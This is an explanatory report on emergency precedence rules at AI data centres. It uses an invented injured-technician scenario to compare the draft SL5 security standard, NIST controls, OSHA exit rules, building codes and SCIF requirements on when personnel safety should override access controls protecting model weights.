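# When Personnel Safety Overrides Security Access Controls in AI Emergencies

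## What conflict does a safety-over-security rule settle?

A safety-over-security rule lets people bypass a security control when obeying it could endanger someone's life or health. Such rules are particularly relevant to companies that build advanced AI systems, because some of their most valuable assets are model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so operators keep the servers that hold them behind security access controls. These are physical or digital measures, such as badge readers on doors, that restrict who can enter a place, use a system or issue a command. On an ordinary day they delay staff only slightly, but in a fire or after an injury they can trap a person in a room, delay a rescuer, or keep someone from the switch that would end the danger.

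A precedence rule sets in advance which requirement takes priority when safety and security conflict. If the operator has not written one, whoever is at the door has to decide.

### The injured technician

Suppose a technician is working at night in a locked hall whose servers hold model weights. The hall has two interlocking doors, so one opens only after the other has shut, and the inner door opens only when two authorised people present their badges together. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) specifies interlocking doors and a two-person rule for the most sensitive AI sites. The technician's colleague, the only other authorised person on the shift, has stepped out when a power cabinet faults. The discharge burns the technician and throws her to the floor. Smoke begins to spread, but the servers keep running. Her colleague is outside with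 one badge. A guard joins him, and a fire crew arrives some minutes later, but neither the guard nor the crew has a badge for the hall.

### Hazards in AI facilities

*Managing Safety in Data Centers When You Can't Power Down* (Gregg and Hardin, 2026) ranks electrical hazards as the top safety concern in large AI data centres, which contain everything from high-voltage substations to low-voltage panels. Gregg and Hardin work for Wesco, which supplies safety equipment, but *Introducing the Data Center Safety Awareness Certificate*, from the data centre operator STACK Infrastructure, also describes crews working around live electrical systems, inside secure areas that have to stay in operation during the work.

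One result can be an arc flash, an explosive discharge of current through the air. In 2022 one burned three workers at an electrical cabinet in Google's data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, according to CBS News' *Google data center has electrical explosion, causing injuries*. A closer parallel to the technician's injury, though not to the locked hall around her, comes from Google's site at Saint-Ghislain in Belgium. In March 2026 a 34-year-old electrical tester there connected cables that had unexpectedly become live. The blast burned 12% of his body, and doctors kept him in an induced coma for five days, according to IBTimes UK's *Google and Microsoft AI Data Centre Workers Report Electrocution, Tuberculosis, Squalid Housing* (2026). The Belgian labour inspectorate closed its inquiry without finding a breach. The tester's protective suit was in a locked equipment room. By his account in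 Antena 3's *Cum sunt exploatați muncitorii români pe șantierele centrelor de date din Europa*, he went without it because fetching it would have added 15 minutes while people waited.

One fault could plausibly cause both the injury and the smoke. Engineers at Texas A&M (2026) found that the causes of data-centre fires tend to overlap. For example, a mistake in installing a battery can set off an arc flash, which ignites other components.

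The batteries are themselves a hazard. Nearly every data centre holds many lithium-ion cells for backup power, according to a researcher quoted in University of Waterloo's *Hidden risks in AI data centres spark new battery safety research*. A failing cell can enter thermal runaway, a chemical reaction that produces heat faster than the cell can shed it and spreads to neighbouring cells. In Daejeon, South Korea, in September 2025, contractors were moving old batteries out of a government server room as a precaution when one pack in the basement went into thermal runaway. More than 200 firefighters with 60 engines fought the fire, which burned for 22 hours. Talib (2025) notes in *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* that the batteries had stood within 60 centimetres of live servers, and that failing cells give off hydrogen, carbon monoxide and hydrogen fluoride, which collect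 quickly in confined spaces.

How often this happens is less clear. IAFF's *Data centers are booming* (2025), from the North American firefighters' union, calls data-centre fires rare. That is compatible with the report in Bizo's *Mitigating lithium-ion fire risks* (2026) that major ones have become gradually more frequent, partly because of lithium-ion batteries. Bizo cites a June 2026 fire in a New Delhi battery room.

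Many data centres put out fires by flooding the room with gas, since water ruins electronics, but the gas can also hurt people. Carbon dioxide concentrated enough to smother a fire will also kill a person, and inert gases work by lowering the oxygen level in the room. Staff who can walk leave before the gas is released, but the technician cannot leave. Bizo finds that gas delays thermal runaway in a battery fire by only a few minutes, and that only sustained cooling, in practice with water, stops the spread.

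An AI model that controls a robot arm or laboratory equipment, such as a furnace or chemical-dispensing machine, can injure someone without any fire or electrical fault. If an arm pins a worker against a bench, the person beside her may lack the login needed to stop the arm, even if every door in the building is open.

### Getting out, getting in to help, and stopping

The technician's emergency involves three acts, and they put different things at risk.

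Letting people out weakens security the least, because the door only has to open from the inside, for a few seconds, for people the operator has already admitted. The operator still risks an outsider slipping in as they leave, or an insider using the confusion to carry a drive out. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Security Systems* (2025), its design criteria for locks and alarms, describes a motion sensor that releases a magnetic lock whenever someone inside walks past the door. A person outside who hears the click can open the door and walk in. The same criteria nevertheless forbid any exit reader that would stop people from leaving freely. This freedom does little for the technician, because she cannot reach the door.

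She needs to get in quickly to help. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, says in *4-minute Rescue Requirement for Fixed Work Locations* that when a shock stops the heart's normal rhythm, someone should begin cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) within four minutes, because brain damage or death can follow. The staffing rule based on that figure covers power plants and substations, but the medical reason for it applies equally in a data hall. For workplaces generally, OSHA (2007) expects emergency care within three to four minutes where electrocution is possible and nobody on site has first-aid training.

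Getting through the gate of a secure data centre can use up those minutes. In ASIS International's *Challenges to Incident Response at Secured Data Centers*, a fire researcher and a battalion chief from Loudoun County, Virginia, home to more than 200 data centres, describe entrances that admit one vehicle at a time and may not fit a ladder truck. Guards stop crews to record licence plates and identities, and in extreme cases have inspected the underside of fire engines. Inside, crews face a maze with few markings to show where the batteries are, and security policy typically rules out maps. They depend on a single employee to guide them, and smoke may overcome that employee.

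Letting people in also exposes far more than letting them out. People the operator has never vetted stand among running servers with tools, possibly for hours. An impostor dressed as a paramedic would gain the physical access that the building's security is meant to prevent. Rescuers also work better with information that operators prefer to hide, such as the site's layout and interior camera feeds. But keeping rescuers out can endanger the equipment too, since a crew without a key may force its way in. Fire Engineering's *Firefighting Considerations in “Tech Hotels”* warns that a crew breaking through the wall beside an interior door could strike high-voltage equipment on the other side. It also urges crews to do as little damage as possible because the machines may hold irreplaceable data.

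If the technician is lying against live metal, somebody must cut the current before anyone touches her, because a rescuer who takes her arm could also be shocked. Stopping equipment mainly puts availability at risk. Switching off a server interrupts whatever depends on it but does not by itself give anyone the model weights. Neal, Gregg and Collins caution firefighters in *Response Considerations for Data Centers* that an accidental shutdown can have security and economic effects across the country. A saboteur could also use any stop switch that bystanders can reach.

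Halting a model does not cut the power. A command that ends the model's computation would leave the faulty cabinet live, so it would not help the technician. It might be the only thing that helps the worker pinned by a robot arm, provided the arm stops safely when it no longer receives instructions.

An operator could therefore write a different rule for each action. The operator might let anyone leave at any time, admit fire crews with an escort, put a power cut-off within reach of everyone in the hall, and still require two approvals before anyone shuts down a model that hospitals rely on.

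### Whose safety, and which controls

Personnel safety means protecting people at or near a system from death or injury. In the invented case, those people are the technician, her colleague and the fire crew once it arrives. Public safety concerns everyone else, such as people a criminal could harm with a stolen model. The distinction matters if the weights in the hall would be dangerous if stolen, because the locks then protect the public as well as the company's property, and the conflict is partly between the safety of two groups of people.

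Emergency access is entry, a login or a command that an operator allows outside normal authorisation because of an emergency. A guard grants it by opening the inner door for a paramedic who has no badge. Break-glass access is emergency access that the operator has prepared beforehand, through an account or procedure that bypasses the normal permission checks and triggers an alert and a review. The colleague might open a sealed envelope, use the password inside to log in to the power controls, and cut the current to the cabinet. The login would alert the security team at once, and someone would later review what he did.

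Dual authorisation requires two authorised people to approve a command before it runs. An operator might require it before anyone copies weights to a portable drive. Two-person integrity requires two authorised people to be present in a protected area at all times. Both assume that two people are available and able to act. In the technician's hall, one of the two is on the floor, so a control meant to prevent theft by someone acting alone also blocks a rescuer who is alone.

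The names of the two main kinds of electric lock are easy to misread. When the power fails, a fail-safe lock unlocks and a fail-secure lock stays locked against entry. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), explains that both terms describe the door from the side of someone trying to enter. People inside can ordinarily leave through either kind by turning the handle, although NIH mentions high-security areas where the door also stays electrically locked from the inside until someone scans a credential.

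Magnetic locks are the common example of fail-safe locks, since they need current to stay shut and release when the power fails. The US Department of Defense points out that a power cut can leave an unstaffed site with such locks unsecured until guards arrive. An electric strike, the powered catch in a door frame, can be either fail-safe or fail-secure. A fail-secure strike holds the bolt when the power fails, so a person outside needs a key. Suppose the fault that injured the technician also cuts power to the door. A fail-safe lock would let in the colleague and the fire crew, but also any thief nearby. A fail-secure lock would keep them all out until someone used a key or forced the door.

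### Three forms of precedence rule

Under the simplest rule, safety always comes first, so a threat to someone's life or health overrides every access control, whatever is behind the door. The Defense Department's provision on exit readers works this way within a narrow scope, allowing a reader to record who leaves but not to stop anyone from leaving. Applied to every part of the technician's case, the rule would let the colleague in with one badge and the fire crew in with none, and it would let anyone who could reach the breaker cut the power. The rule allows people to act quickly because nobody at the door has to weigh safety against security. The objection is that someone could get into the hall by faking an emergency.

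A rule can instead put safety first under stated conditions. The operator decides beforehand which conditions override the access control, such as a sounding fire alarm, a confirmed injury or the presence of an escort. Some conditions take effect automatically, as with the magnetic locks NIH describes, which a fire-alarm or sprinkler signal can release. Others depend on a person's judgment. The Defense Department wants security staff to watch interlocking entry booths over a video intercom, so that they can assess the situation and open the inner door by hand when authorised. Stated conditions make a false emergency harder to exploit and give a later reviewer something definite to check, but a real emergency may not meet them. If the technician's hall unlocks only on a fire alarm and the smoke has not yet reached a detector, the colleague stays locked out.

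Case-by-case judgement leaves the decision to someone assessing the particular situation. NIH calls for an individual assessment of each specialty laboratory, covering safety, security and containment, and the Defense Department tells designers to balance security against life safety, fire-alarm connections and everyday convenience. People can make these design judgements with the drawings in front of them and experts to consult. A shift supervisor would be judging in much worse conditions, on the telephone, with smoke in the corridor and four minutes to get help to someone whose heart has stopped. But the supervisor may know something that no rule anticipated, for instance that the hall has just filled with carbon dioxide and the colleague would collapse beside the technician.

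One site can use all three, with exits that always open, entry that depends on an alarm or an escort, and a named person who decides whether to halt a model.

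## What do AI security standards and developers say about emergencies?

The interlocking doors and two-person rule in the technician's case come from the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The draft has no rules for emergency entry or exit, or for whether safety takes precedence over security, and several of its controls would slow her rescue. An operator adopting it would have to find emergency rules in building law or in the standards it builds on, or write them.

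### A voluntary draft aimed at state attackers

SL5, or Security Level 5, is a term from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. RAND's researchers mapped 38 ways to attack an AI developer, estimated how feasible each one was, and proposed five security levels, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology. They considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to sophisticated state operations. A developer at Level 5 could plausibly defeat even the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hacking organisations. This definition covers whom a developer can keep out, so two companies could both meet it even if a paramedic had to wait one minute to enter one and twenty minutes to enter the other.

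The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project inside the same institute, wants AI companies to have the option of reaching Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. No company is required to do so. The March 2026 text of the standard is labelled "preliminary draft" and version 0.1. In *About The Security Level 5 Task Force*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) date the latest update, still version 0.1, to 4 June 2026 and expect to refine the standard significantly.

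Thiergart and colleagues began with the requirements that take years to meet, such as construction, hardware and staff vetting. That may be why emergencies are missing, since an operator can write an evacuation plan in a few weeks. This explanation is weaker for doors, because an override switch or a second exit has to go into the building plans, and the Task Force says it started with construction because nobody can add such things at short notice.

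The draft's threat model assumes an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. This adversary can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, and it starts with access that a state has built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research. They want to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its "covered models" (those the company has designated as needing Level 5 protection), its research, and the data going in and out. Their list of attack routes includes insiders and physical intrusion, but not fire or injury. Because the threat model covers only attackers, it does not account for people whom the locks might hurt. Some suspicion of emergency exceptions still makes sense, since an attacker with a billion dollars could stage a medical emergency.

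The draft places everything sensitive in Red Zones, hardened areas where people may store or process protected information. Operators build them to a subset of the US rules for SCIFs, rooms approved for highly classified intelligence. Systems that use the weights directly sit in weight enclaves, isolated networks within the Red Zones. The technician's hall would be a Red Zone containing a weight enclave.

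### The double doors

Thiergart and colleagues specify interlocking double doors at every Red Zone entry and exit. The doors have multi-factor authentication, which requires more than one proof of identity, and sensors that detect anyone slipping in behind another person. The draft does not address whether people must authenticate to leave, or how the doors behave when the power fails or a fire alarm sounds.

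The interlock would hinder the technician's rescue even after somebody had authorised it. A sensor could register two paramedics with a stretcher as one authorised person with an intruder close behind. A fire hose has to pass through both doors, but the interlock is designed to prevent both from being open at once. While a firefighter held the inner door open for the stretcher, the outer door would stay shut and the next crew couldn't enter.

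Building codes may supply part of what the draft lacks. In *E61-24*, Woestman, Grove and O'Neil (2024) proposed allowing such interlocked doors on exit routes under the International Building Code, a model code. According to iDigHardware, a website about door hardware, the model codes are to require override switches with posted instructions and to allow no more than one set of these doors on any exit path. A site with one set at the building entrance and another at the hall could exceed that limit.

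### The second person and the escort

Only staff with SenL-5 clearance, the highest of the Task Force's five levels for vetting employees, may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two-person integrity applies there at all times. By that standard, the technician's colleague broke the rule before the cabinet faulted, when he stepped out and left her alone. If he had stayed, he could have raised the alarm and started CPR once the current was off. Two-person integrity puts a second person within reach of the same explosion, but it can protect people as well as weights if a third cleared person covers breaks or both people leave together.

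The rule becomes hard to apply once she is hurt, because the draft does not specify whether an unconscious person counts as one of the two required people. If she counts, her colleague can satisfy the rule by walking in alone. If not, he has to wait for another SenL-5 holder, and there isn't one on her shift.

Thiergart and colleagues require two people in the room but do not specify how an operator should enforce that. An operator could use a lock that refuses a single badge, or an alarm that sounds whenever one person is alone inside. With the alarm, the colleague could enter at once and the guards would follow. Either method would meet the wording of the draft, but the choice could decide whether anyone reaches the technician within OSHA's four minutes.

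Everyone without SenL-5 clearance needs a continuous escort who has it, and the operator must log everything the visitor does. The requirement covers vendors and even staff one level down, so it would cover the fire crew and, unless he held the clearance, the guard. The colleague is the only available escort. He would have to follow the crew into smoke, presumably without breathing apparatus, and he could not stay with all of them if they split up to search. When the paramedics carried the technician out, only one authorised person would remain in the hall, one short of the required two, just as the firefighting began. If the colleague went with her to the hospital, the crew would have no escort.

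An operator could try to get local firefighters cleared to SenL-5 in advance. The vetting includes a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form, interviews with the applicant and referees, and rescreening every 13 months. A fire service probably wouldn't put every crew through that for one operator. Training more SenL-5 staff in first aid and keeping more of them on each shift seems more practical, but neither would equip them to fight a battery fire.

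The draft does include response times, taken from the SCIF rules. Guards must answer an intrusion alarm within five minutes if protected material is accessible outside locked containers, and within 15 minutes if staff have locked it away. Thiergart and colleagues set these limits with intruders in mind. Guards who arrived within five minutes could still be too late if the technician's heart had stopped, and the draft gives them no authority to help.

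### Calling for help from inside

Other requirements make it harder for anyone to learn that she is hurt. Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones from Red Zones, so she has no mobile phone and nobody can see her on a screen. The walls have acoustic insulation against eavesdropping, which may also muffle a shout. Firefighters' radios are wireless devices too, and even if a guard allowed the radios in, the walls' shielding against radio signals might cut the firefighters off from their commander outside.

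The ban may also conflict with the video intercom that the US Defense Department wants at interlocking booths. That depends on whether the space between the doors counts as part of the Red Zone, which the draft does not define. A wired alarm button without a microphone would appear to comply with the draft, and it would tell the guards that someone needed help, but only if the person could reach it.

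The draft expressly makes an exception for safety codes only in its rule on windows. It bans windows, but where a safety code requires one, the operator may install a shielded window that does not open. A firefighter might be able to see the technician through it, if the optical shielding allowed, but nobody could get her out through it without breaking it.

### Commands that need two people

The same problem arises with commands. The draft leaves each company to choose which ones need dual authorisation, with emphasis on operations involving covered models or the cryptographic keys protecting them. At least one of the people approving an operation on the weights must hold SenL-5 clearance.

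Cutting power to the technician's cabinet involves neither a model nor a key, so an operator could follow the draft and still let one person do it. Another operator might require a second approver for every shutdown, to stop a single insider from ruining a long training run. The colleague would then have to find that approver while the technician was still touching live metal. Halting a model that drives a robot arm is closer to what the draft emphasises, at least if it is a covered model, and a worker pinned by the arm has no more time than the technician.

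Thiergart and colleagues want operators to enforce dual authorisation technically. One method they name is cryptographic split knowledge, in which each person holds only part of a secret. If someone holding half of a well-made key is unconscious, firefighters cannot break the key as they could break through a door. An operator can reduce this danger by giving parts of the secret to several people so that any two can act, but it has to do so before the emergency.

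The draft builds on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) catalogue of security controls and reproduces NIST's text for each control it adapts. In the discussion attached to dual authorisation, NIST asks organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals "when immediate responses are necessary to ensure public and environmental safety". This creates no exception, since an organisation could consider the risk and still require both approvals. The wording clearly covers a fire that might spread beyond the site, but it covers an injury to one employee inside a locked hall only if "public" includes the staff.

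The Task Force's own guidance directly follows the caution but does not address it. Thiergart and colleagues explain that dual authorisation guards against a single compromised person, and that companies need it all the more because their vetting is weak against sophisticated adversaries. They then cover who must approve and how to enforce it. They do not exempt any command, name an official who may approve alone, or set a time after which one approval is enough. An operator may leave stop commands off its list of commands that need dual authorisation, which would solve the worker's problem, but the draft neither recommends nor warns against this.

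The omission matters more because dual authorisation would be new to many organisations. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems* groups controls from the catalogue into standard sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and none of the sets includes dual authorisation. A company could therefore meet the high baseline without having to decide who would give the second approval during a fire.

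### Signed code, and what an open door exposes

Inside a weight enclave, the draft allows only software that the operator has already tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write and run code there interactively. This hardly affects the technician, because a person can open a circuit breaker without running code. It could affect the worker under the robot arm. If an engineer realises that a three-line script inside the enclave would halt the model, she cannot run it until it has been tested and signed. Any software meant to stop a model from within the enclave therefore has to be tested and signed before an emergency. Outside the enclaves, the draft allows experimental code to run in confined environments.

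Some of the draft's other technical controls keep protecting the weights after the door has been opened. Data reaches the AI chips encrypted, and only the chips decrypt it. A physical limit on the enclave's outgoing connection prevents anyone from sending the weights out over the network in a reasonable time. If these controls worked as intended, someone posing as a paramedic would have great difficulty stealing a usable model, even with ten minutes beside a server. Opening the door by mistake would then do less damage, which would strengthen the case for opening it in doubtful cases.

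The hardware available when the draft appeared could not yet support that argument. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that commercial chips fall short of their requirements and that chip vendors leave physical attacks out of their threat models. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on the server's main processor to keep their memory isolated. Encryption also protects less against sabotage, such as a device that someone posing as a rescuer hides behind a rack. For now, security still depends a good deal on doors and escorts, so a company that relaxes them in an emergency gives up more protection than it would with the finished design.

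### What a site could inherit

The March draft has no rules for emergency entry or egress, or for whether safety or security takes precedence. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, part of the June revision, repeats the double doors and the two-person requirement but has no emergency rule either. The March draft's list of open questions does not include emergency access. The closest question is how far separate Red Zones should share power, cooling and fire suppression.

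An SL5 site could still have emergency rules, because the standard is an overlay, a set of additions that adjusts an existing catalogue of controls without replacing it. Thiergart and colleagues count 43 controls in the June revision and expect a Level 5 site to adopt most of the controls in existing high-security baselines as well. Those baselines may supply some of what the draft lacks.

NIST's catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, comes closest to a precedence rule. One control provides for an "audited override" of automated access controls. The organisation decides in advance which conditions justify an override and which roles may use it, and the system records each use. NIST's first example of such a condition is a threat to human life. An operator could name a confirmed injury as the condition and the security shift leader as the role,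 and the colleague could then enter on one badge. The control is part of NIST's rules on access to information systems, so it applies more obviously to a login or a command than to a door, though a badge reader is also an automated access control.

NIST suggests that an organisation can grant building access by role, for example to emergency medical staff. It provides for fire detectors that alert emergency responders automatically, and notes that some responders may need authorisations or clearances to enter. It also requires emergency lighting along evacuation routes and covers emergency power shutoff. The SL5 draft includes none of these provisions. It does adapt a control on who may enter without an escort, but that control tends to restrict access rather than ease it.

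An SL5 site would not automatically inherit every control in NIST's catalogue, because a control applies at a site only if a baseline or the operator selects it. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, a third-party listing, places the control on temporary and emergency user accounts in both the moderate and high baselines, so an SL5 site would probably adopt it. Such accounts could help someone log in, but they do not open doors. The override for threats to human life would apply in the technician's hall only if the operator selected it or the Task Force adopted a baseline that includes it.

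The other weak point is that inherited rules can contradict the new ones. If an operator adopts NIST's suggestion and authorises paramedics by role, the SL5 draft still requires a SenL-5 escort for them. A security manager could reasonably argue that the stricter and more specific requirement wins, since the purpose of an overlay is to tighten the catalogue. A safety manager could answer that the overlay leaves the catalogue's requirements in place, including one designed for threats to life. The draft lacks a precedence rule that would settle the disagreement.

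Two other documents might cover emergencies. The draft leaves detailed vetting rules, operational safeguards and unusual cases to a separate Sensitivity Levels Framework, so if the Task Force has written an emergency exception to the escort requirement, it might be there. The SCIF rules may also contain an emergency provision, but it would apply only if it fell within the subset of those rules that a company adopts. The company chooses that subset to suit the threats it has prioritised, which may be theft of the weights alone or may also include sabotage. Its own chief security officer or site security manager then certifies the result, in place of a government authority.

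NIST is also developing its own overlays for AI systems, which are a second place where a rule of this kind could appear. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and was collecting comments on an outline for one of the overlays in early 2026.

### The developers' own rules

Security staff from the leading companies contributed to the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues thank, among others, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, OpenAI's chief information security officer, and a former chief information security officer at Google DeepMind, but add that these people do not necessarily endorse everything in the document. The draft is therefore some evidence of what specialists from these companies have discussed, but very little evidence of what would happen at the companies' own facilities in an emergency. It does not show whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind have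 settled any of the questions it leaves open.

A company can have an emergency rule and keep it private. NIST tells organisations to protect their system security plans from unauthorised disclosure, and a plan that listed the conditions for skipping the escort would help anyone trying to impersonate a fire crew. Data-centre operators already withhold building maps from real fire crews for similar reasons. The lack of a published rule is therefore weak evidence that a company has none. Secrecy doesn't show that a good rule exists either, because a company that had never considered the matter could also cite security. An auditor who reads the plan, or a local fire service that has practised getting into the hall, could provide better evidence without publishing the details.

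Organizations can publish their order of priority for emergencies with little risk to security. GCSB's *Emergency Procedures* (2025), part of the security manual issued by New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, covers the evacuation of buildings that hold classified information. It instructs staff to log off, put away storage media and lock safes before they leave, but also states that the safety of personnel is of paramount importance. If smoke leaves no time to lock a safe, the statement about safety means that staff should leave it unlocked. Publishing this priority does not help an intruder open the locks. An AI company could likewise publish that personnel safety comes first while keeping its override codes, and the names of the people who hold them, secret.

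## Must a secure building let people out and rescuers in?

US law requires a secure building to let people out. Employers must make sure staff can always open exit doors from the inside, and even the rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets must meet fire and life safety codes. Whether rescuers can get in depends more on the operator. The rules for those rooms require staff to admit emergency crews, but a private AI company has to follow those rules only if it adopts them or agrees to them in a contract.

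### Exit doors in US workplaces

The federal regulation on workplace exits, OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes* (29 CFR 1910.36), requires that employees be able to open exit route doors from the inside at all times without keys, tools or special knowledge. An exit route starts at any point in the workplace and ends at a place of safety, so the rule covers the doors of the technician's hall as well as the door to the street. A lock that people inside the hall could open only with a badge would break the rule, because the badge would function as a key.

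The regulation also bans any device or alarm whose failure could restrict emergency use of the exit. This affects interlocking double doors such as those in the SL5 draft, because the second door may not open if the first jams ajar or a faulty sensor registers the first as open. An operator that installs such doors has to make sure that a fault doesn't block the way out.

Most workplaces need at least two exit routes, as far apart as practical, so that one fire is unlikely to block both. An employer may rely on a single route only if everyone could still get out safely, given the number of employees and the size and layout of the building. Even a hall with only two people in it can need a second exit, because a burning cabinet beside the only door would trap them.

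Exits must be openable even when only one person is inside, such as a technician working alone on the night shift. When a company asked whether it could keep its exit doors locked at night while a watchman made his rounds, OSHA (1973) replied that people had to be able to open them from the exit side without a key. A knob or handle was acceptable if its use was obvious even in the dark.

Employers may lock exit doors from the inside only in mental, penal and correctional facilities. Even there, supervisors must be on duty continuously and the employer must have a plan for getting everyone out. The regulation has no exception for valuable property or trade secrets.

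### The locked doors at Hamlet

On 3 September 1991, a hydraulic line came apart at the Imperial Foods chicken plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, and sprayed fluid towards the gas flames under a cooking vat. According to witnesses in the U.S. Fire Administration's *Chicken Processing Plant Fires* (1991), smoke filled much of the plant in under two minutes. One or two breaths of smoke that heavy can disable a person. The fire injured 54 people and killed 25, almost all of them by smoke inhalation.

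Several employees headed to the loading dock, where one door was locked and a trailer blocked the other way out. Some took refuge in a large cooler next to the dock but did not pull its sealed door shut, and 12 people died there. The break room's outside door was also locked. Seven more people died in the processing room, where the fire cut them off from any escape route, so unlocking the outside doors might not have saved them.

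People still dispute why the owner had the doors locked. The worker who padlocked one of them said that the owner wanted to stop employees from stealing chicken, but other supervisors played this down, and the company had built the enclosure around that door to keep out flies. The Hamlet fire is therefore uncertain evidence about the dangers of security policy specifically, but much better evidence for the wording of the exit rule. Only a handful of employees knew that the doors were locked, and one maintenance worker said that managers had turned down a request for a key. Nobody had time to find out who held the keys during the two minutes in which the smoke thickened.

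Federal safety rules already prohibited such locks, but the U.S. Fire Administration found that North Carolina's safety regulator had never inspected the plant in its 11 years of operation. An AI company that kept inspectors out of its most secure halls would lose the same check on illegal locks.

### Exits that open after a delay

The main model codes allow some exit doors to stay locked briefly when someone tries to leave. These codes are the National Fire Protection Association's Life Safety Code (NFPA 101) and the International Code Council's International Building Code, and each becomes law where a state or city adopts it. Both normally require an exit door to open with a single motion, but iDigHardware's *Decoded* (2026) describes an exception for delayed-egress locks. A person pushes on the door for up to three seconds, with no more than 15 pounds of force. An alarm sounds at the door,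 and the lock releases 15 seconds later. The official who enforces the code may approve a 30-second delay.

The countdown cannot be reversed once it starts, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Door locking requirements in NFPA 101*. Afterwards someone must re-arm the lock by hand, which gives guards a chance to find out who went through and why. The 15-second delay might also be useful to an AI operator, because it could give a guard time to check on camera whether the person leaving was carrying a drive.

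To limit the danger, the codes require sprinklers or automatic fire detection throughout the building, and the lock must release at once if the power fails or the fire protection system detects a fire. The Hamlet plant had no fire alarm and no working sprinklers, so it could not have qualified.

The immediate release still depends on equipment detecting the fire. According to iDigHardware, the triggers under NFPA 101 are the sprinkler system, one heat detector or two smoke detectors. A manually pulled alarm is not among them, so a person who sees flames before the detectors react may have to wait the full 15 seconds. In smoke like that at Hamlet, a person could be disabled within that time, because one or two breaths are enough.

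The waits can also add up, because NFPA 101 sets no limit in most buildings on the number of delayed locks along one route. A hall door and a building door could together hold people for 30 seconds, or for a minute if the official had approved the longer delay for both. The International Building Code allows only one such lock per route in most buildings, and the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *2020 fire code Section 1010 Doors* (2020) sets the same general limit. The NFPA codes also typically confine these locks to spaces whose contents are of low or ordinary hazard, so a room full of lithium-ion batteries may not qualify.

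OSHA's phrase "at all times" seems to rule out even a short wait, but a companion regulation, 29 CFR 1910.35, treats employers who comply with the exit provisions of NFPA 101 as complying with OSHA's.

Controlled-egress locks are stricter and hold people inside until an evacuation is necessary. iDigHardware notes that the codes allow them only in certain health care units. For example, ANSI's *Locked doors security barricade life safety hazard* explains that NFPA 101 permits locked exits in newborn nurseries to prevent abductions. Even these locks must release quickly in an emergency, and automatically when the sprinklers or smoke detectors operate. The codes base the exception on patients' needs rather than the size of the possible loss, although an AI company could argue that stolen weights might harm far more people than one abduction.

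### Open from inside, locked from outside

The *2021 IBC Commentary* (International Code Council, 2022) explains that an operator may lock the outside of an exit door to anyone without a key, card, fob or code, as long as people inside can open it without tools, keys or special knowledge.

This is possible because the two sides of the lock work separately. The outside handle doesn't open the door until the reader accepts a credential. The inside handle or push bar connects mechanically to the latch, so one movement withdraws the latch and any bolt linked to it. After the person leaves, a spring-loaded closer shuts the door and it latches again.

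A delayed-egress lock has to release when the power fails, but whether people outside can then get in depends on the hardware. If only a magnet holds the door, anyone can open it from either side. If the delay is part of a latching push bar, losing power cancels the delay but leaves the latch in place, as iDigHardware explains in reply to a reader. People inside can still push the bar to leave, while anyone outside needs a key. An operator worried that a thief might cut the power to open the doors can therefore use a latching push bar to avoid that risk without trapping anyone.

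### SCIFs have to follow the fire code

The standard governing SCIFs does not exempt them, though they would have the strongest case for exemption of any building. ICS 705-1, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), requires SCIF design and construction to comply with NFPA 101 and with NFPA 1, the association's fire code.

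The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* requires every door in a SCIF's perimeter to meet the applicable building, safety and accessibility codes "as determined by the Authority Having Jurisdiction", meaning whoever enforces those codes at the site. A security officer therefore cannot decide alone that a room is too sensitive to have a working exit.

A SCIF has an emergency-exit-only door where the building code requires another way out. The door has no handle or lock on the outside. An alarm monitors it day and night, and a sounder at the door goes off whenever someone opens it. Because the door opens freely from the inside, an insider could still leave through it with a stolen drive, but the alarm partly makes up for this by immediately alerting guards to which door was opened.

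Under early editions of the federal lock specification, a person leaving a SCIF often had to perform two operations, such as turning back a bolt and then turning a handle. iDigHardware's *Decoded* (2025) reports that the 2012 edition changed this by requiring locks on normally occupied rooms to open from the inside with one motion. The release also has to work with one hand, without tight grasping, pinching or twisting of the wrist. This requirement comes from accessibility rules, but it would also help someone whose hands had just been burned by an arc flash.

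The specification makes an exception for rooms that people do not normally occupy, such as telecommunications closets. Deadbolts intended for these rooms need not open with a single motion, provided that the door is not part of a required exit route. OSHA defines an exit route as starting at any point in the workplace. That definition gives an AI company little support for treating a server hall as one of these rooms, even if people enter it only to repair machines, as the technician had when the cabinet faulted.

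SCIF designers have also had to provide emergency communication while guarding against eavesdropping. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center allows loudspeakers connected to the outside if life safety rules require them. It allows two-way systems only when absolutely necessary for safety or security, and they must alert the occupants whenever sound can leave the room. An AI operator could use a similar wired intercom in a hall where it otherwise bans microphones. The technician could call for help if she could reach the button, and everyone in the hall would know when the line was open.

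### Admitting rescuers without clearance

An exit that opens freely does not help someone who cannot walk to it. If the door is exit-only, rescuers cannot open it to reach that person, because it has no handle or keyhole on the outside.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center has a separate rule for entry. Staff must let emergency crews and their equipment in and escort them "to the degree practical", so they must admit a fire crew even if nobody is free to escort it. Other people without clearance must have a cleared escort at all times, so an electrician has to wait outside until one is available.

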